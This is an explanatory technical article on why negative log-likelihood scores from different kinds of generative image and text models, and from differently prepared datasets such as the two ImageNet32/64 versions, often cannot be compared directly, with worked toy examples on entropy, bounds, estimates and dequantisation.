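# Why negative log-likelihoods from different kinds of generative model are often not comparable

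## What a negative log-likelihood measures

A generative model is a probability distribution fitted to examples of data such as images, sentences or molecules. Researchers often rank these models by negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to an item, averaged over data not used in training. A lower NLL is better. Papers usually report NLL to two decimals, and a difference of a few hundredths can determine which method ranks first.

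However, some reported negative log-likelihoods (NLLs) are exact, some are upper bounds, and some are estimates that may be too high or too low. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) warned that the NLLs of different methods "are often not directly comparable" because of differences in data preparation, the conversion from continuous to discrete probabilities, and the type of estimator. The type of estimator is the hardest of these to identify from a published number, and an example small enough to compute by hand makes it clearer.

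### Probabilities, code lengths and units

Two distributions matter. The data distribution, written p, is the source that produces the data; nobody chose it and, for photographs or prose, nobody can write it down. The model, written q, is the distribution that the researchers fitted. They keep back some data as a test set x₁, …, xₙ and compute

NLL = −(1/n) × [log q(x₁) + … + log q(xₙ)].

The test set has to be held out because a model can score very well on its training data by memorising it. *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) gives the extreme case of a lookup table of training images, which produces convincing pictures but has a poor likelihood on new images. Ordinary models show a smaller gap between training and test scores. The best network in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), which predicts an image one colour value at a time,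 scored 2.93 on the training images and 3.00 on the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

For example, a source emits four symbols, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A uniform model gives each symbol probability 1/4, and a better model gives them 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.15. With logarithms to base 2, the uniform model assigns every symbol −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits, so its NLL is 2.00 bits per symbol. The better model assigns 1.32 bits to A, 1.74 to B and 2.74 to each of C and D. Its NLL is the average of these values weighted by how often the symbols occur, which is 1.78 bits per symbol.

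NLL in bits is the size of the file that a model could compress the data into, apart from a small overhead. To transmit the symbols in as few zeros and ones as possible, a sender should give short codewords to common symbols, and the ideal length for a symbol of probability q is −log₂ q bits. The uniform model corresponds to the codewords 00, 01, 10 and 11. A sender who knew the true probabilities would use 0, 10, 110 and 111, which average 1.75 bits per symbol. The better model's ideal lengths are not whole numbers, but arithmetic coding comes very close to them on long messages.

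Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For images, authors usually report bits per dimension, which is the NLL in base-2 logarithms divided by the number of values in a data point. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, which makes 3,072 values. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, and a model that treats all 256 as equally likely scores exactly 8 bits per dimension. The 3.00 above corresponds to 9,216 bits, or 1,152 bytes, for an image that takes 3,072 bytes uncompressed.

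Reporting conventions differ between datasets. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* reports its result on MNIST, a set of black-and-white handwritten digits, as 79.20 nats per image, which is about 0.15 bits per dimension over 784 pixels.

Dividing the NLL by an image's thousands of dimensions makes large differences look small. On CIFAR-10, 0.01 bits per dimension is 31 bits per image, a factor of nearly two billion in the probability of a typical image. It also hides some differences that a viewer would notice at once. Theis and colleagues describe a mixture that draws from a good model 1% of the time and produces noise the other 99%. The mixture assigns any image at least a hundredth of the probability that the good model does, so its NLL is higher by at most log 100, or 4.61 nats. On CIFAR-10 that is about 0.002 bits per dimension. A ranking by NLL therefore reflects how well models describe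 the data and can differ from a ranking by how their samples look.

### Entropy and KL divergence

No model in the four-symbol example can beat 1.75 bits on average. The reason takes two lines of algebra. Over an endless test set, the average becomes an expectation under the data distribution, and adding and subtracting log p(x) splits it in two:

expected NLL = −Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)].

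The term −Σ p(x) log p(x) is the entropy of the data. It contains no q, so it is the same for every model. The remaining term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data distribution to the model, which is the extra negative log-likelihood that results from q differing from p. In the example the entropy is 1.75, the uniform model's KL divergence is 0.25, and the better model's is 0.03.

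KL divergence is never negative, and the proof shows what that depends on. For any positive t, ln t is at most t − 1. Putting t = q(x)/p(x) and averaging over the data gives

−KL = Σ p(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)] ≤ Σ q(x) − Σ p(x) ≤ 1 − 1 = 0.

The last step uses the fact that the model's probabilities sum to no more than 1. A model whose probabilities sum to exactly 1 is normalised. For a normalised model, the entropy is the lowest possible expected NLL, and the model reaches it only by matching the data distribution. If the "probabilities" sum to more than 1, the proof fails and the expected NLL can fall below the entropy.

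Research on how models improve with size uses the same split under other names. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) calls the NLL the cross-entropy loss, its entropy part the irreducible loss, and its KL part the reducible loss.

Nobody knows the entropy of real data. Computing it requires the true probability of each item, but a dataset contains only the items, nearly all of which occur once. There are about 10^7398 possible images of CIFAR-10's size, far too many to estimate their probabilities by counting. The expected NLL of any normalised model is an upper bound on the entropy, but the size of the gap is unknown.

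Researchers usually estimate the entropy by extrapolation. Henighan and colleagues trained models of increasing size, fitted the loss with a curve that falls towards a constant, and took the constant as the entropy. For 32 × 32 web images they got 2.20 nats per colour value, or 3.17 bits. This assumes that an infinitely large model of their type would match the data exactly; otherwise, the constant also includes some KL divergence. They found no meaningful estimate for natural language.

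The entropy of text is still hard to estimate. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how many bits language models need per character as the preceding context grows. On web text the figure was still falling at around 10,000 characters, although on poems it seemed to approach a plateau. This makes the floor hard to determine, and their curves are consistent with an old conjecture that the entropy per character tends to zero. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) used a floor of 0.317 nats per byte for web text from August 2026, within a range from 0.260 to 0.334. The top of that range is 28% above the bottom.

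Ranking models does not require knowing the entropy of the data. When two normalised models are scored on the same data, the entropy appears in both scores and cancels in the difference. The uniform model scores 2.00 − 1.78 = 0.22 bits worse than the better one, which is the difference between their KL divergences and can be calculated without knowing that the entropy is 1.75 bits. The data must be the same because different sources have different entropies, which would not cancel.

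### Continuous data and negative scores

Many models treat a pixel's brightness or an atom's position as continuous and assign it a probability density. The density must be multiplied by the width of an interval to give a probability. A density can exceed 1, so the negative log-likelihood can be less than zero.

The continuous analogue of entropy is differential entropy, the average of minus the log of the data's own density. For example, a length that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and half a metre has a density of 2 and a differential entropy of −log₂ 2 = −1 bit when measured in metres. In millimetres, its density is 1/500 and its differential entropy is +8.97 bits. The change of unit adds log₂ 1000 bits to the differential entropy and to the NLL of every model of those lengths. KL divergence doesn't change, because it contains a ratio of two densities and the unit cancels.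 The NLL therefore still splits into entropy and KL divergence, with differential entropy in place of entropy, as long as both models use the same unit.

Negative scores are common in practice. In *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences*, Yu, OuYang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial distribution by taking 100 MNIST digits and adding Gaussian noise of variance 0.01 to each of the 784 pixels. The methods they compared scored between −535.54 and −685.75. Because the distribution is known, we can calculate the lowest possible average score, which is about −688 nats. Gaussian noise of that variance has a differential entropy of −0.884 nats per pixel, or −692.8 for the image, and the choice among 100 barely overlapping digits adds ln 100 = 4.6. The best score, which is based on a sampled approximation, is about 2.4 nats above this minimum.

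A negative number cannot be the length of a message, so the code-length reading needs a further step. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 steps, each step has width 1/256, and turning density into probability adds 8 bits per dimension. Guth and colleagues applied this to greyscale photographs of 64 × 64 pixels. Their model put the differential entropy at −11.4 decibels per dimension, a logarithmic unit in which ten decibels are a factor of ten; that is about −3.8 bits, and after the conversion they report 4.20 bits per dimension. The constant depends on the scaling. *StAD* (2026), which presents a faster way to compute likelihoods, has pixels running from −1 to 1, where the steps are twice as wide, and so adds 7. A reader who overlooked the constant could misjudge a comparison by several bits. (Adding the constant assumes that the density is flat within each step; dequantisation, which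 adds noise to whole-number pixels before scoring, is the more careful route.)

### Exact values, upper bounds and estimates

Everything so far supposes that someone can compute q(x). Whether they can depends on how the model is built.

A flow turns simple noise into data through an invertible map. Scoring an image means running the map backwards, looking up the density of the resulting noise, and correcting for how much the map stretches or squeezes space at that point. An autoregressive model, the design behind *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* and most language models, predicts each value from those before it and multiplies the predicted probabilities. Both kinds of model are normalised by construction and yield an exact NLL.

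A latent-variable model first draws some hidden variables, then draws the data given those. The variational autoencoder is the best-known example. The probability of an image is a sum or integral over every setting of the hidden variables that might have produced it. The model is properly normalised, but when it uses a neural network, this probability usually can't be computed exactly. Papers instead report the negative of the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which can be computed. The ELBO is never above the log-likelihood, so its negative is never below the NLL.

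An energy-based model gives each data point x an energy E(x), low for plausible data and high for implausible data, and sets

q(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z,

where Z, the normalising constant, is the sum or integral of exp(−E(x)) over all possible data. Designers like the freedom: as *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) explains, essentially any neural network can serve as the energy. The price is Z. The NLL is the average energy on the test set plus log Z, and Z ranges over every image that could exist, so researchers have to approximate it. An error in log Z passes straight into the published score.

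Let the reporting error be the published number minus the model's true NLL. Then, in expectation over test sets,

**reported number = entropy of the data + KL divergence + reporting error.**

The reporting error is zero for an exact value, zero or more for an upper bound, and can be positive or negative for an estimate. Guth and colleagues sort published NLLs the same way. They note that an upper bound on the NLL is still an upper bound on the entropy of the data, but an estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on it.

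The uniform model of the four-symbol source can be written as an energy-based model with energy 0 for every symbol. Each symbol then has a score of exp(0) = 1, so the true normalising constant is 4 and the NLL is log₂ 4 = 2.00 bits. If a sampling method estimates the constant as 3.2, the reported NLL is log₂ 3.2 = 1.68 bits, which is below the entropy and makes the worse model appear better than the better one. The entropy is no longer a lower bound because each symbol has been assigned a probability of 1/3.2 = 0.3125, and the four probabilities sum to 1.25. No decodable code could give four symbols 1.68 bits each. An estimate of 5, too high by the same factor, would have given an NLL of 2.32 bits.

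Suppose instead that the better model has hidden variables and its published figure is an upper bound 0.30 bits above its true negative log-likelihood. The published figure is then 2.08 bits, which makes the model look worse than the uniform model, whose exact value is 2.00 bits.

| Model | Scored by | Entropy | KL divergence | Reporting error | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | exact value | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 2.00 |
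| Better | exact value | 1.75 | 0.03 | 0 | 1.78 |
| Uniform | estimate, constant put at 3.2 | 1.75 | 0.25 | −0.32 | 1.68 |
| Better | upper bound | 1.75 | 0.03 | +0.30 | 2.08 |

In the toy example, we can tell that 1.68 is too low because we can calculate the entropy, which is 1.75. We don't know the entropy of real images and text, so an estimate below it looks like a good result.

A bound can still settle some comparisons. The MNIST table in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* ranks exact values, upper bounds and approximations together, in nats, and marks which are which. DRAW, a latent-variable model, is listed at "≤ 80.97". It beats an autoregressive model at 81.30, because its true NLL can't be higher than its bound. It may or may not beat another autoregressive model at 80.54, because its true NLL could be 80.9 or 80.1. A deep belief network, whose normalising constant is intractable,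 is listed at "≈ 84.55", just ahead of an unmarked 84.68. That lead of 0.13 nats can't be interpreted without knowing how large the approximation error could be and in which direction it runs.

Even an exact negative log-likelihood can fall below the entropy on a finite test set, because the entropy is a lower bound only in expectation. If 100 symbols from the source happen to include more As than usual, the better model's average falls. Its negative log-likelihood per symbol has a standard deviation of about 0.58 bits, so the average over 100 symbols typically differs from its expected value by 0.06 bits, twice the model's KL divergence. In roughly three out of ten such test sets, the average will be below 1.75 without any mistake in the calculation. With 10,000 symbols the typical deviation is 0.006 bits, and an average below the entropy becomes very unlikely. The uniform model's 1.68,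 by contrast, is below the entropy because of the normalising constant. That model gives every symbol the same negative log-likelihood, so the result would still be 1.68 on a larger test set.

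## Checking that the models were scored on the same data

The entropy of the data cancels from a comparison only if both negative log-likelihoods were computed on the same test data. Results reported on the same named dataset may still come from different data, because researchers resize and crop images, convert them to greyscale or reduce the number of colour levels. Each change produces a data source with its own entropy, and some shift the score by more than two bits per dimension.

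### Two versions of ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Most of the photographs are too large for experiments with likelihoods, so researchers shrink them to 64 × 64 or 32 × 32 pixels and call the results ImageNet64 and ImageNet32. Two research groups have published such sets, each using a different method to shrink the photographs.

The older version comes from *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*. Van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu released their images with the paper because the method used to shrink images can affect how well a model compresses them. They had seen a sign of this in their own results, where one type of network scored 3.86 bits per dimension on ImageNet32 but 3.07 on CIFAR-10, whose images are the same size. They attributed the difference partly to ImageNet's greater variety and partly to CIFAR-10's blurrier images,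 in which neighbouring pixels are more alike and easier to predict.

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter made the newer version for image classification research because the older one has no category labels (*A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR Datasets*, 2017). They tried six methods of shrinking the images and judged each by a classifier's error rate. Five gave nearly the same error, and the sixth, which copies one original pixel for each new one, did worse. They chose the "box" method, which averages the original pixels that fall within each new pixel.

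Averaging matters much more for likelihoods. Without it, detail finer than the new pixels, such as film grain or the weave of a cloth, turns into unpredictable jumps from one pixel to the next. Averaging smooths these out, which is called anti-aliasing. If every original pixel contains independent Gaussian noise, for example, averaging four pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise and so lowers its differential entropy by 1 bit, whereas copying one of the four leaves it unchanged.

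In *Improved Techniques for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Diffusion ODEs* (2023), Zheng, Lu and colleagues scored the same method on both versions of ImageNet32. They used diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and tried two noise schedules. The table gives their results in bits per dimension and the number of images that TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, lists for each version.

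| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliasing | no | yes |
| Training images | 1,281,149 | 1,281,167 |
| Validation images | 49,999 | 50,000 |
| NLL on ImageNet32, first schedule | 3.70 | 3.43 |
| NLL on ImageNet32, second schedule | 3.69 | 3.44 |

The gap is 0.27 bits per dimension with one schedule and 0.25 with the other, or roughly 800 bits per image. It may not equal the difference in entropy between the two versions, because the models may also fit one version better than the other. Guth and colleagues round the gap to 0.3 and apply it to ImageNet64 as well, but Zheng and colleagues measured it only at 32 × 32. Photographs are shrunk more to reach that size, so the gap at 64 × 64 could differ.

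A gap of this size can reverse a ranking. Zheng and colleagues list an earlier diffusion model, VDM, at 3.72 on the older version and another method, Flow Matching, at 3.53 on the newer one. Flow Matching seems to lead by 0.19 bits. Subtracting the measured gap from VDM's score gives about 3.46, which would put VDM ahead by 0.07. This correction is rough because the gap was measured on a different model, but it shows that we can't rank the two methods from the raw figures.

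Rescoring new models on the old images would avoid the problem, but Zheng and colleagues note that the official download of the older version is gone. The file-sharing site Academic Torrents still lists copies under the titles *Downsampled ImageNet 64x64* and *Downsampled ImageNet 32x32*.

### Bit depth, colour and image size

Some researchers keep only the 5 most significant of the 8 bits in each colour value, which leaves 32 levels, because this makes samples look better and only slightly reduces colour accuracy. *Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) reports that its flow scores 3.81 bits per dimension on 8-bit ImageNet64 and 1.76 on the 5-bit version. The second score is lower because the 5-bit data contain less to predict, not because the model is better. A uniform guess needs 8 bits per value on the 8-bit data and 5 on the 5-bit data, and the three omitted bits are the hardest to predict.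 Going by the difference between the two scores, the flow needs about 2.05 bits to encode those three, compared with 3 for a uniform guess.

Menick and Kalchbrenner (2018), in *Generating High Fidelity Images with Subscale Pixel Networks and Multidimensional Upscaling*, measured this more directly. They built an autoregressive model that generates the top three bits of every colour value first and then the lower five. Its score of 3.53 on ImageNet64 is the sum of 0.63 for the top three bits and 2.90 for the lower five, so more than 80% of the NLL comes from fine gradations of brightness that a viewer barely notices. Their model scored 1.41 on 5-bit images, 0.35 better than Glow, and was 0.28 better than Glow on 8-bit images.

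Converting images to greyscale moves the score in the opposite direction. The 4.20 bits per dimension that Guth and colleagues report is for greyscale ImageNet64, and their separate model for the colour version scored 3.36. A colour image still contains more information: the totals are about 41,300 bits for colour and 17,200 for greyscale. The average per value is lower in colour because the red, green and blue values of a pixel are correlated, so a model that has predicted one of them can predict the others more cheaply. A greyscale pixel costs 4.20 bits and a colour pixel 3 × 3.36 = 10.08, so the two additional values cost about 2.94 bits each. (Both scores are estimates, so part of the gap may be reporting error.)

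Image size also affects the score. Adjacent pixels in a larger image of the same scene show points that are closer together, so they are more alike and the negative log-likelihood per value is lower. Menick and Kalchbrenner report 3.53 at 64 × 64, 3.08 at 128 × 128 and 2.97 at 256 × 256. Some of the drop from 64 × 64 to 128 × 128 may be due to anti-aliasing, because they used the older ImageNet64 but made the 128 × 128 images themselves with a method that averages areas.

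### Cropping and the choice of test images

Two sets of 64 × 64 images from the same photographs can differ in what they show. LSUN is a large collection of photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and churches. Kingma and Dhariwal shrank its images to 96 × 96 and took random 64 × 64 crops, each covering 44% of the picture. Shrinking the whole picture to 64 × 64 would have given images of the same size with different statistics. Guth and colleagues include centre crops among the changes that lower entropy, but don't say by how much.

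*Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) uses "ImageNet" data that differ from both standard versions. The images are greyscale patches, 32, 48 or 64 pixels wide, taken from random positions in the photographs. The paper also discards patches with almost no contrast, typically 0.1% to 0.5% of the total. These patches are very easy to predict, so discarding them raises the average NLL. For example, if 0.5% of the patches scored 3 bits per dimension below the rest, discarding them would raise the average by 0.015 bits per dimension.

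Some papers score only part of the test set to save computation. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (2025) uses 10,000 randomly chosen test images for ImageNet64. The curve that Guth and colleagues fitted to the log-probabilities of their greyscale test images has a standard deviation of about 1.35 bits per dimension. With that spread, the average over 10,000 random images has a standard error of 1.35/√10,000, or a little over 0.01 bits per dimension, which is as large as some published differences between models. Most of this error cancels if both models are scored on the same 10,000 images, but not if one of the scores comes from another paper.

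### Changes to the training data

Many researchers use data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, most commonly horizontal flips, to the training set. If the test images stay the same, their entropy doesn't change, and the scores can still be used to compare two trained models.

Guth and colleagues point out that random flips raise the entropy of the training data. The increase is at most 1 bit per image, because a flip is a single yes-or-no choice. A model that matched the flipped data perfectly would also lose at most 1 bit on each unflipped test image. On CIFAR-10 that is 0.0003 bits per dimension, which is negligible.

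Augmentation can improve the fit by much more than this, because it gives the model more examples to learn from. Zheng and colleagues report scores on CIFAR-10 of 2.57 without augmentation and 2.42 with it for their own method, and 2.65 and 2.49 for VDM. Their augmented model was also larger, so the change of 0.15 isn't due to augmentation alone. VDM has the worse score both with and without augmentation, but it would look better if a reader compared its augmented score of 2.49 with the other method's unaugmented 2.57.

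Another problem is that a dataset's official training and test sets may come from different distributions. *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (Xiao, Zenn and Bamler, 2023) found this in SVHN, a popular set of house-number photographs from Google Street View. Models usually score slightly worse on new images, but a diffusion model and a variational autoencoder both scored much better on the test set than on the training set, which suggests that the test set contains a larger share of easy images.

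Xiao and colleagues confirmed the mismatch without training a generative model. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images through the features an image classifier extracts from them. The distance was 3.3 between two random parts of the training set, but 16.7 between part of the training set and part of the test set. When they merged the two sets, shuffled them and split them again, both distances were 3.3 and the models once more scored slightly better on the training images. The mismatch had hardly any effect on classification, which may be why nobody had noticed it.

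Two models scored on the official SVHN test set share the same test data, so the entropy cancels when their scores are compared. The ranking can still be misleading. Suppose the training data for the four-symbol source have the usual probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, but the test data have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, so the most common symbol, A, is even more common. A model that has learned the training distribution perfectly scores 1.75 bits on the training source and 1.40 on the test source. Another model, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, is worse on the training source at 1.78 but better on the test source at 1.31, because it overestimates how often A occurs in the training data and A happens to be more common in the test data.

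### Compressed codes instead of pixels

Many recent image generators model latent codes instead of pixels. A latent code is a much smaller array of numbers that a separate network, the encoder, produces by compressing an image. In *Give Me a Brake!* (2026), for example, the encoder turns a 256 × 256 ImageNet photograph into a 32 × 32 × 4 code and multiplies every number in it by 0.18215. This replaces 196,608 whole numbers with 4,096 continuous ones.

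An NLL for such codes can't be compared with an NLL for pixels. The per-dimension average is taken over 48 times fewer values, and the scale of those values is arbitrary. Multiplying the codes by 0.18215 alone lowers the NLL by 2.46 bits per dimension (−log₂ 0.18215). The encoder also discards fine detail, and the NLL for the codes doesn't include the bits needed to restore it. There may be many of them, given how much of Menick and Kalchbrenner's score came from the least visible bits.

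Two models of latent codes are comparable with each other only if they use the same encoder and the same scaling. With different encoders they have different data, even if both started from the same photographs. (Language models have a similar problem when they split text into different tokens.)

### What to look for in a paper's data section

A usable description of the data states the dataset version, image size, bit depth, colour format, any cropping, which test images were scored, any augmentation used in training, and whether the likelihood is for pixels or latent codes. Guth and colleagues found that published results often lacked such details, so they had to make assumptions to compile their comparison table. They assumed that a paper used the older ImageNet64 if it cited van den Oord and colleagues for the dataset, and that it used no augmentation if it didn't mention any.

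The citation doesn't always show which version of the dataset a paper used. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* cites only the 2009 paper on the original ImageNet in its experimental setup, so it could have used either version. The number of images is a better clue, because 49,999 validation images indicate the older version and 50,000 the newer. The code is a better guide still, and it can contradict the paper. The paper on TarFlow, a recent flow, describes centre crops, but Guth and colleagues inspected the code and found that cropping was switched off for ImageNet64.

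If the version remains unknown, some comparisons are still possible because the newer version is easier. Suppose model A scores 3.60 on the older ImageNet32 and model B's paper doesn't identify the version. If B scores 3.70, A is probably ahead, by 0.10 if B also used the older version and by more if it used the newer one. If B scores 3.50, it leads by 0.10 if it used the older version. But if it used the newer one, its score would correspond to about 3.77 on the older version, and A would lead. In that case, the models can't be ranked without knowing which version B used.

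## Exact likelihoods, and what happens when pixels are whole numbers

If two papers used the same test data, the next thing to check is how each computed q(x). Autoregressive models can compute it exactly through the chain rule of probability, and flows can do so through the change-of-variables formula. For images, however, a flow's exact value is a density, while pixels are whole numbers. Converting the density to a probability for whole-number pixels usually gives only an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood or an estimate of it.

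### The chain rule

An autoregressive model takes the values of a data point in a fixed order, such as left to right and top to bottom, and multiplies its predictions for them:

q(x) = q(x₁) × q(x₂ | x₁) × … × q(x_D | x₁, …, x_{D−1}),

where D is the number of values. Suppose a model of two black-or-white pixels gives the first a probability of 0.6 of being white and, if it is white, gives the second a probability of 0.9. Two white pixels then have probability 0.54 and cost 0.74 + 0.15 = 0.89 bits.

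The likelihood needs no intractable normalising constant. For each colour value, the network outputs 256 positive numbers and divides them by their sum, so each prediction sums to 1. Summing the product of all the predictions over the last value therefore leaves the product of the earlier ones, and repeating this for each earlier value gives a total of 1. Computing the likelihood of a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,072 sums of 256 terms, whereas an energy-based model would need one sum over about 10^7398 images.

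When two models assign exact probabilities to whole-number data, a difference between their scores is a difference in fit. PixelCNN, an autoregressive network from 2016, scores 3.14 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, and its successor PixelCNN++ scores 2.92. Nielsen and Winther (2020), in *Closing the Dequantization Gap*, retrained both and got the same figures. Apart from sampling error in the test set, the KL divergence of PixelCNN++ is therefore smaller by 0.22 bits per dimension, or 676 bits per image.

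### The change-of-variables formula

A flow maps each data point x to a point z = f(x) whose density p₀ is simple, usually a standard Gaussian. In one dimension the density of x is

q(x) = p₀(f(x)) × |f′(x)|.

The slope is there because f maps a short interval around x to an interval |f′(x)| times as wide around z, and both must contain the same probability.

For example, let x be a brightness between 0 and 256, and let f(x) = (x − 100)/20. A brightness of 130 maps to z = 1.5, where the standard Gaussian has density 0.1295. Multiplying by the slope of f, 1/20, gives q(130) = 0.00648, which is a negative log-likelihood of 7.27 bits. Omitting the slope would give 2.95 bits, but the "density" would then integrate to 20 instead of 1.

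With many dimensions, the slope becomes the absolute determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives of f, which is the factor by which f expands or shrinks volumes. For a general matrix the cost of this determinant grows roughly as the cube of D, so designers choose maps that make it cheap. TarFlow, which Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) presented in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*, splits the image into patches and transforms each number in a patch by

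zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) × exp(−αᵢ),

where a network computes μᵢ and αᵢ from the earlier patches only. The matrix is then triangular, and its determinant is the product of the factors exp(−αᵢ). *STARFlow* (2025), which builds on TarFlow, describes this kind of step as next-token prediction with an affine transformation, meaning a shift and a rescaling. TarFlow stacks several such layers and reverses the order of the patches between them. In nats, the score of an image is

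−ln q(x) = ½‖z‖² + (D/2) ln 2π + the sum of all αᵢ over all layers.

A flow could make the first term small by shrinking every image towards zero, but that would require large values of α, which would raise the last term. The middle term is a constant 1.33 bits per dimension. Zhai and colleagues omit it from their training loss, so anyone who reads a score off a loss curve has to add it back. In *Jet*, Kolesnikov, Pinto and Tschannen (2024) keep all the constants in their flow's training objective. They suggest checking that a model that treats every image as equally likely scores about 8 bits per dimension.

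(Continuous-time flows replace the stack of layers with a differential equation, and their scores depend on a numerical solver.)

When the data are truly continuous, a flow's negative log-likelihood is as exact as an autoregressive model's, and any difference between two flows scored in the same units reflects only how well each fits the data.

### Densities that score without limit

Theis and colleagues point out that whole-number data have a differential entropy of minus infinity. All of a pixel's probability is on 256 points, which have zero total width on the real line, so a density can be arbitrarily high there and still integrate to 1. The entropy therefore gives no finite lower bound on the NLL.

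We can write the four-symbol source's A, B, C and D as the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, and fit a density made of four narrow Gaussians, one centred on each number and weighted by its true probability. If each Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average score is −0.25 bits per symbol. At 0.01 it is −3.57 bits, at 0.001 it is −6.89, and every further tenfold narrowing lowers it by another 3.32. All of these scores are below the source's entropy of 1.75 bits, even though the densities are normalised and the scores are exact. A held-out test set does not expose the problem, because the test data take the same four values.

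Ordinary training can produce such solutions. Hoogeboom, Cohen and Tomczak (2020), in *Learning Discrete Distributions by Dequantization*, used gradient descent to fit a single two-dimensional Gaussian to data that took only the values (0, 1) and (1, 0). A Gaussian has only one peak, but it can narrow onto the line through both points, which allows its likelihood to grow without limit.

Researchers deal with this in three ways, and the resulting numbers mean different things.

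### Evaluating the density at the raw pixel and adding 8 bits

The simplest practice is to evaluate the density at the stored pixel values and multiply by the width of a bin, the interval that belongs to one whole number. Guth and colleagues did this for greyscale photographs by adding 8 bits to their differential entropy, which gave 4.20 bits per dimension. Their entropy of −11.4 decibels means that the average uncertainty about a pixel equals that of a uniform distribution over 7.2% of the brightness range (10^−1.14 = 0.072), or 18.5 of the 256 levels. Log₂ 18.5 is 4.21, which matches their 4.20 up to rounding.

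The conversion assumes that the density is constant within each bin. In the one-dimensional flow above, each bin has width 1, so the density at 130 gives 7.27 bits. The model's actual probability for the bin from 130 to 131 is 0.00624, or 7.33 bits, so the shortcut is 0.05 bits too low. At a brightness of 70, on the other side of the peak, the shortcut again gives 7.27 bits, but the bin's probability gives 7.22, so the shortcut is 0.05 bits too high. Because the error can have either sign, the shortcut is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the exact value.

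The errors are small here because the density is 20 levels wide. They can be large when the density is very narrow, as it might be for a pixel on a blank background. For example, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of a tenth of a level, centred on the stored value, gives that pixel a negative log-likelihood of −2.00 bits. The negative log-probability of a whole number can't be below zero bits, because no probability exceeds 1.

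This could have affected the 4.20. Guth and colleagues trained their model on images with added noise that went down to a standard deviation of less than a hundredth of a brightness step, so it could have partly learned the grid of allowed pixel values. They mention quantisation as a possible cause of a dip in one of their other measurements at about that scale. If the density does peak at the allowed values, 4.20 is too low, but they don't report a score with added noise that would show whether it does.

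### Adding uniform noise

The second practice is uniform dequantisation. Researchers add a random number between 0 and 1 to every whole-number value and score the density at the noisy point. This removes the advantage of the spikes, because nearly all the noisy points fall between them. The narrow Gaussians of width 0.01, which scored −3.57 bits on the bare symbols, score worse than 800 bits on the noisy ones.

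Theis and colleagues showed that the result is an upper bound on the NLL of a proper model of the whole numbers. Let P(x) be the true probability of a whole-number image x, u the noise, y = x + u the noisy image, p(y) its density and q(y) the model's density. Each x is the corner of a cube with sides of length 1, and Q(x) is the total probability that q assigns to that cube. Then

−∫ p(y) log q(y) dy
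= −Σ P(x) ∫ log q(x + u) du
≥ −Σ P(x) log ∫ q(x + u) du
= −Σ P(x) log Q(x).

The first line is the score a paper would report, averaged over unlimited test data. The second line follows because a noisy image lands in the cube of x with probability P(x) and is uniformly distributed within it. The third follows from Jensen's inequality, because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. The last line is the NLL of Q, which is a normalised model of whole-number images because the cubes fill the space without overlapping.

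The noise also gives the data a usable entropy. Each cube has volume 1, so the density of the noisy data is equal to P(x) everywhere inside the cube of x, and

−∫ p(y) log p(y) dy = −Σ P(x) log P(x).

The differential entropy of the uniformly noised data equals the discrete entropy of the original images. No flow can therefore have a negative log-likelihood below that entropy on the noisy data, except by chance on a finite test set.

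The reporting error depends on how uneven the density is within a cube. For example, if the bin for a single pixel value has density 0.9 in its first half and 0.1 in its second, the bin's probability is 0.5, so its negative log-likelihood is 1 bit. With uniform noise, half the draws give 0.15 bits and half give 3.32, an average of 1.74. The excess of 0.74 bits is the KL divergence from the uniform noise to the model's distribution within the bin, which would be zero if the density were flat.

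Two flows scored with uniform noise can be compared directly, because both scores are exact for the same noisy data and differ only in how well each density fits those data. A flow can't be compared this way with an autoregressive model, because only the flow's score includes a penalty for uneven density within the cubes.

### Learning the noise

A neural network finds it hard to produce a density that is flat inside every cube and drops sharply at the edges. Ho, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Flow++*, therefore trained a second flow to choose the noise, a method they named variational dequantisation. If r(u | x) is the density of the noise for image x, then

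−log Q(x) ≤ the average over r of [log r(u | x) − log q(x + u)].

Uniform noise is the special case in which r is 1 everywhere. The bound has the same form as the ELBO, with the noise as the hidden variable, and it is tight when the noise follows the model's distribution inside the cube. In the example, that means drawing the noise from the first half of the bin 90% of the time, so r is 1.8 there and 0.2 in the second half. The ratio q/r is then 0.5 for every draw, which gives the exact score of 1 bit.

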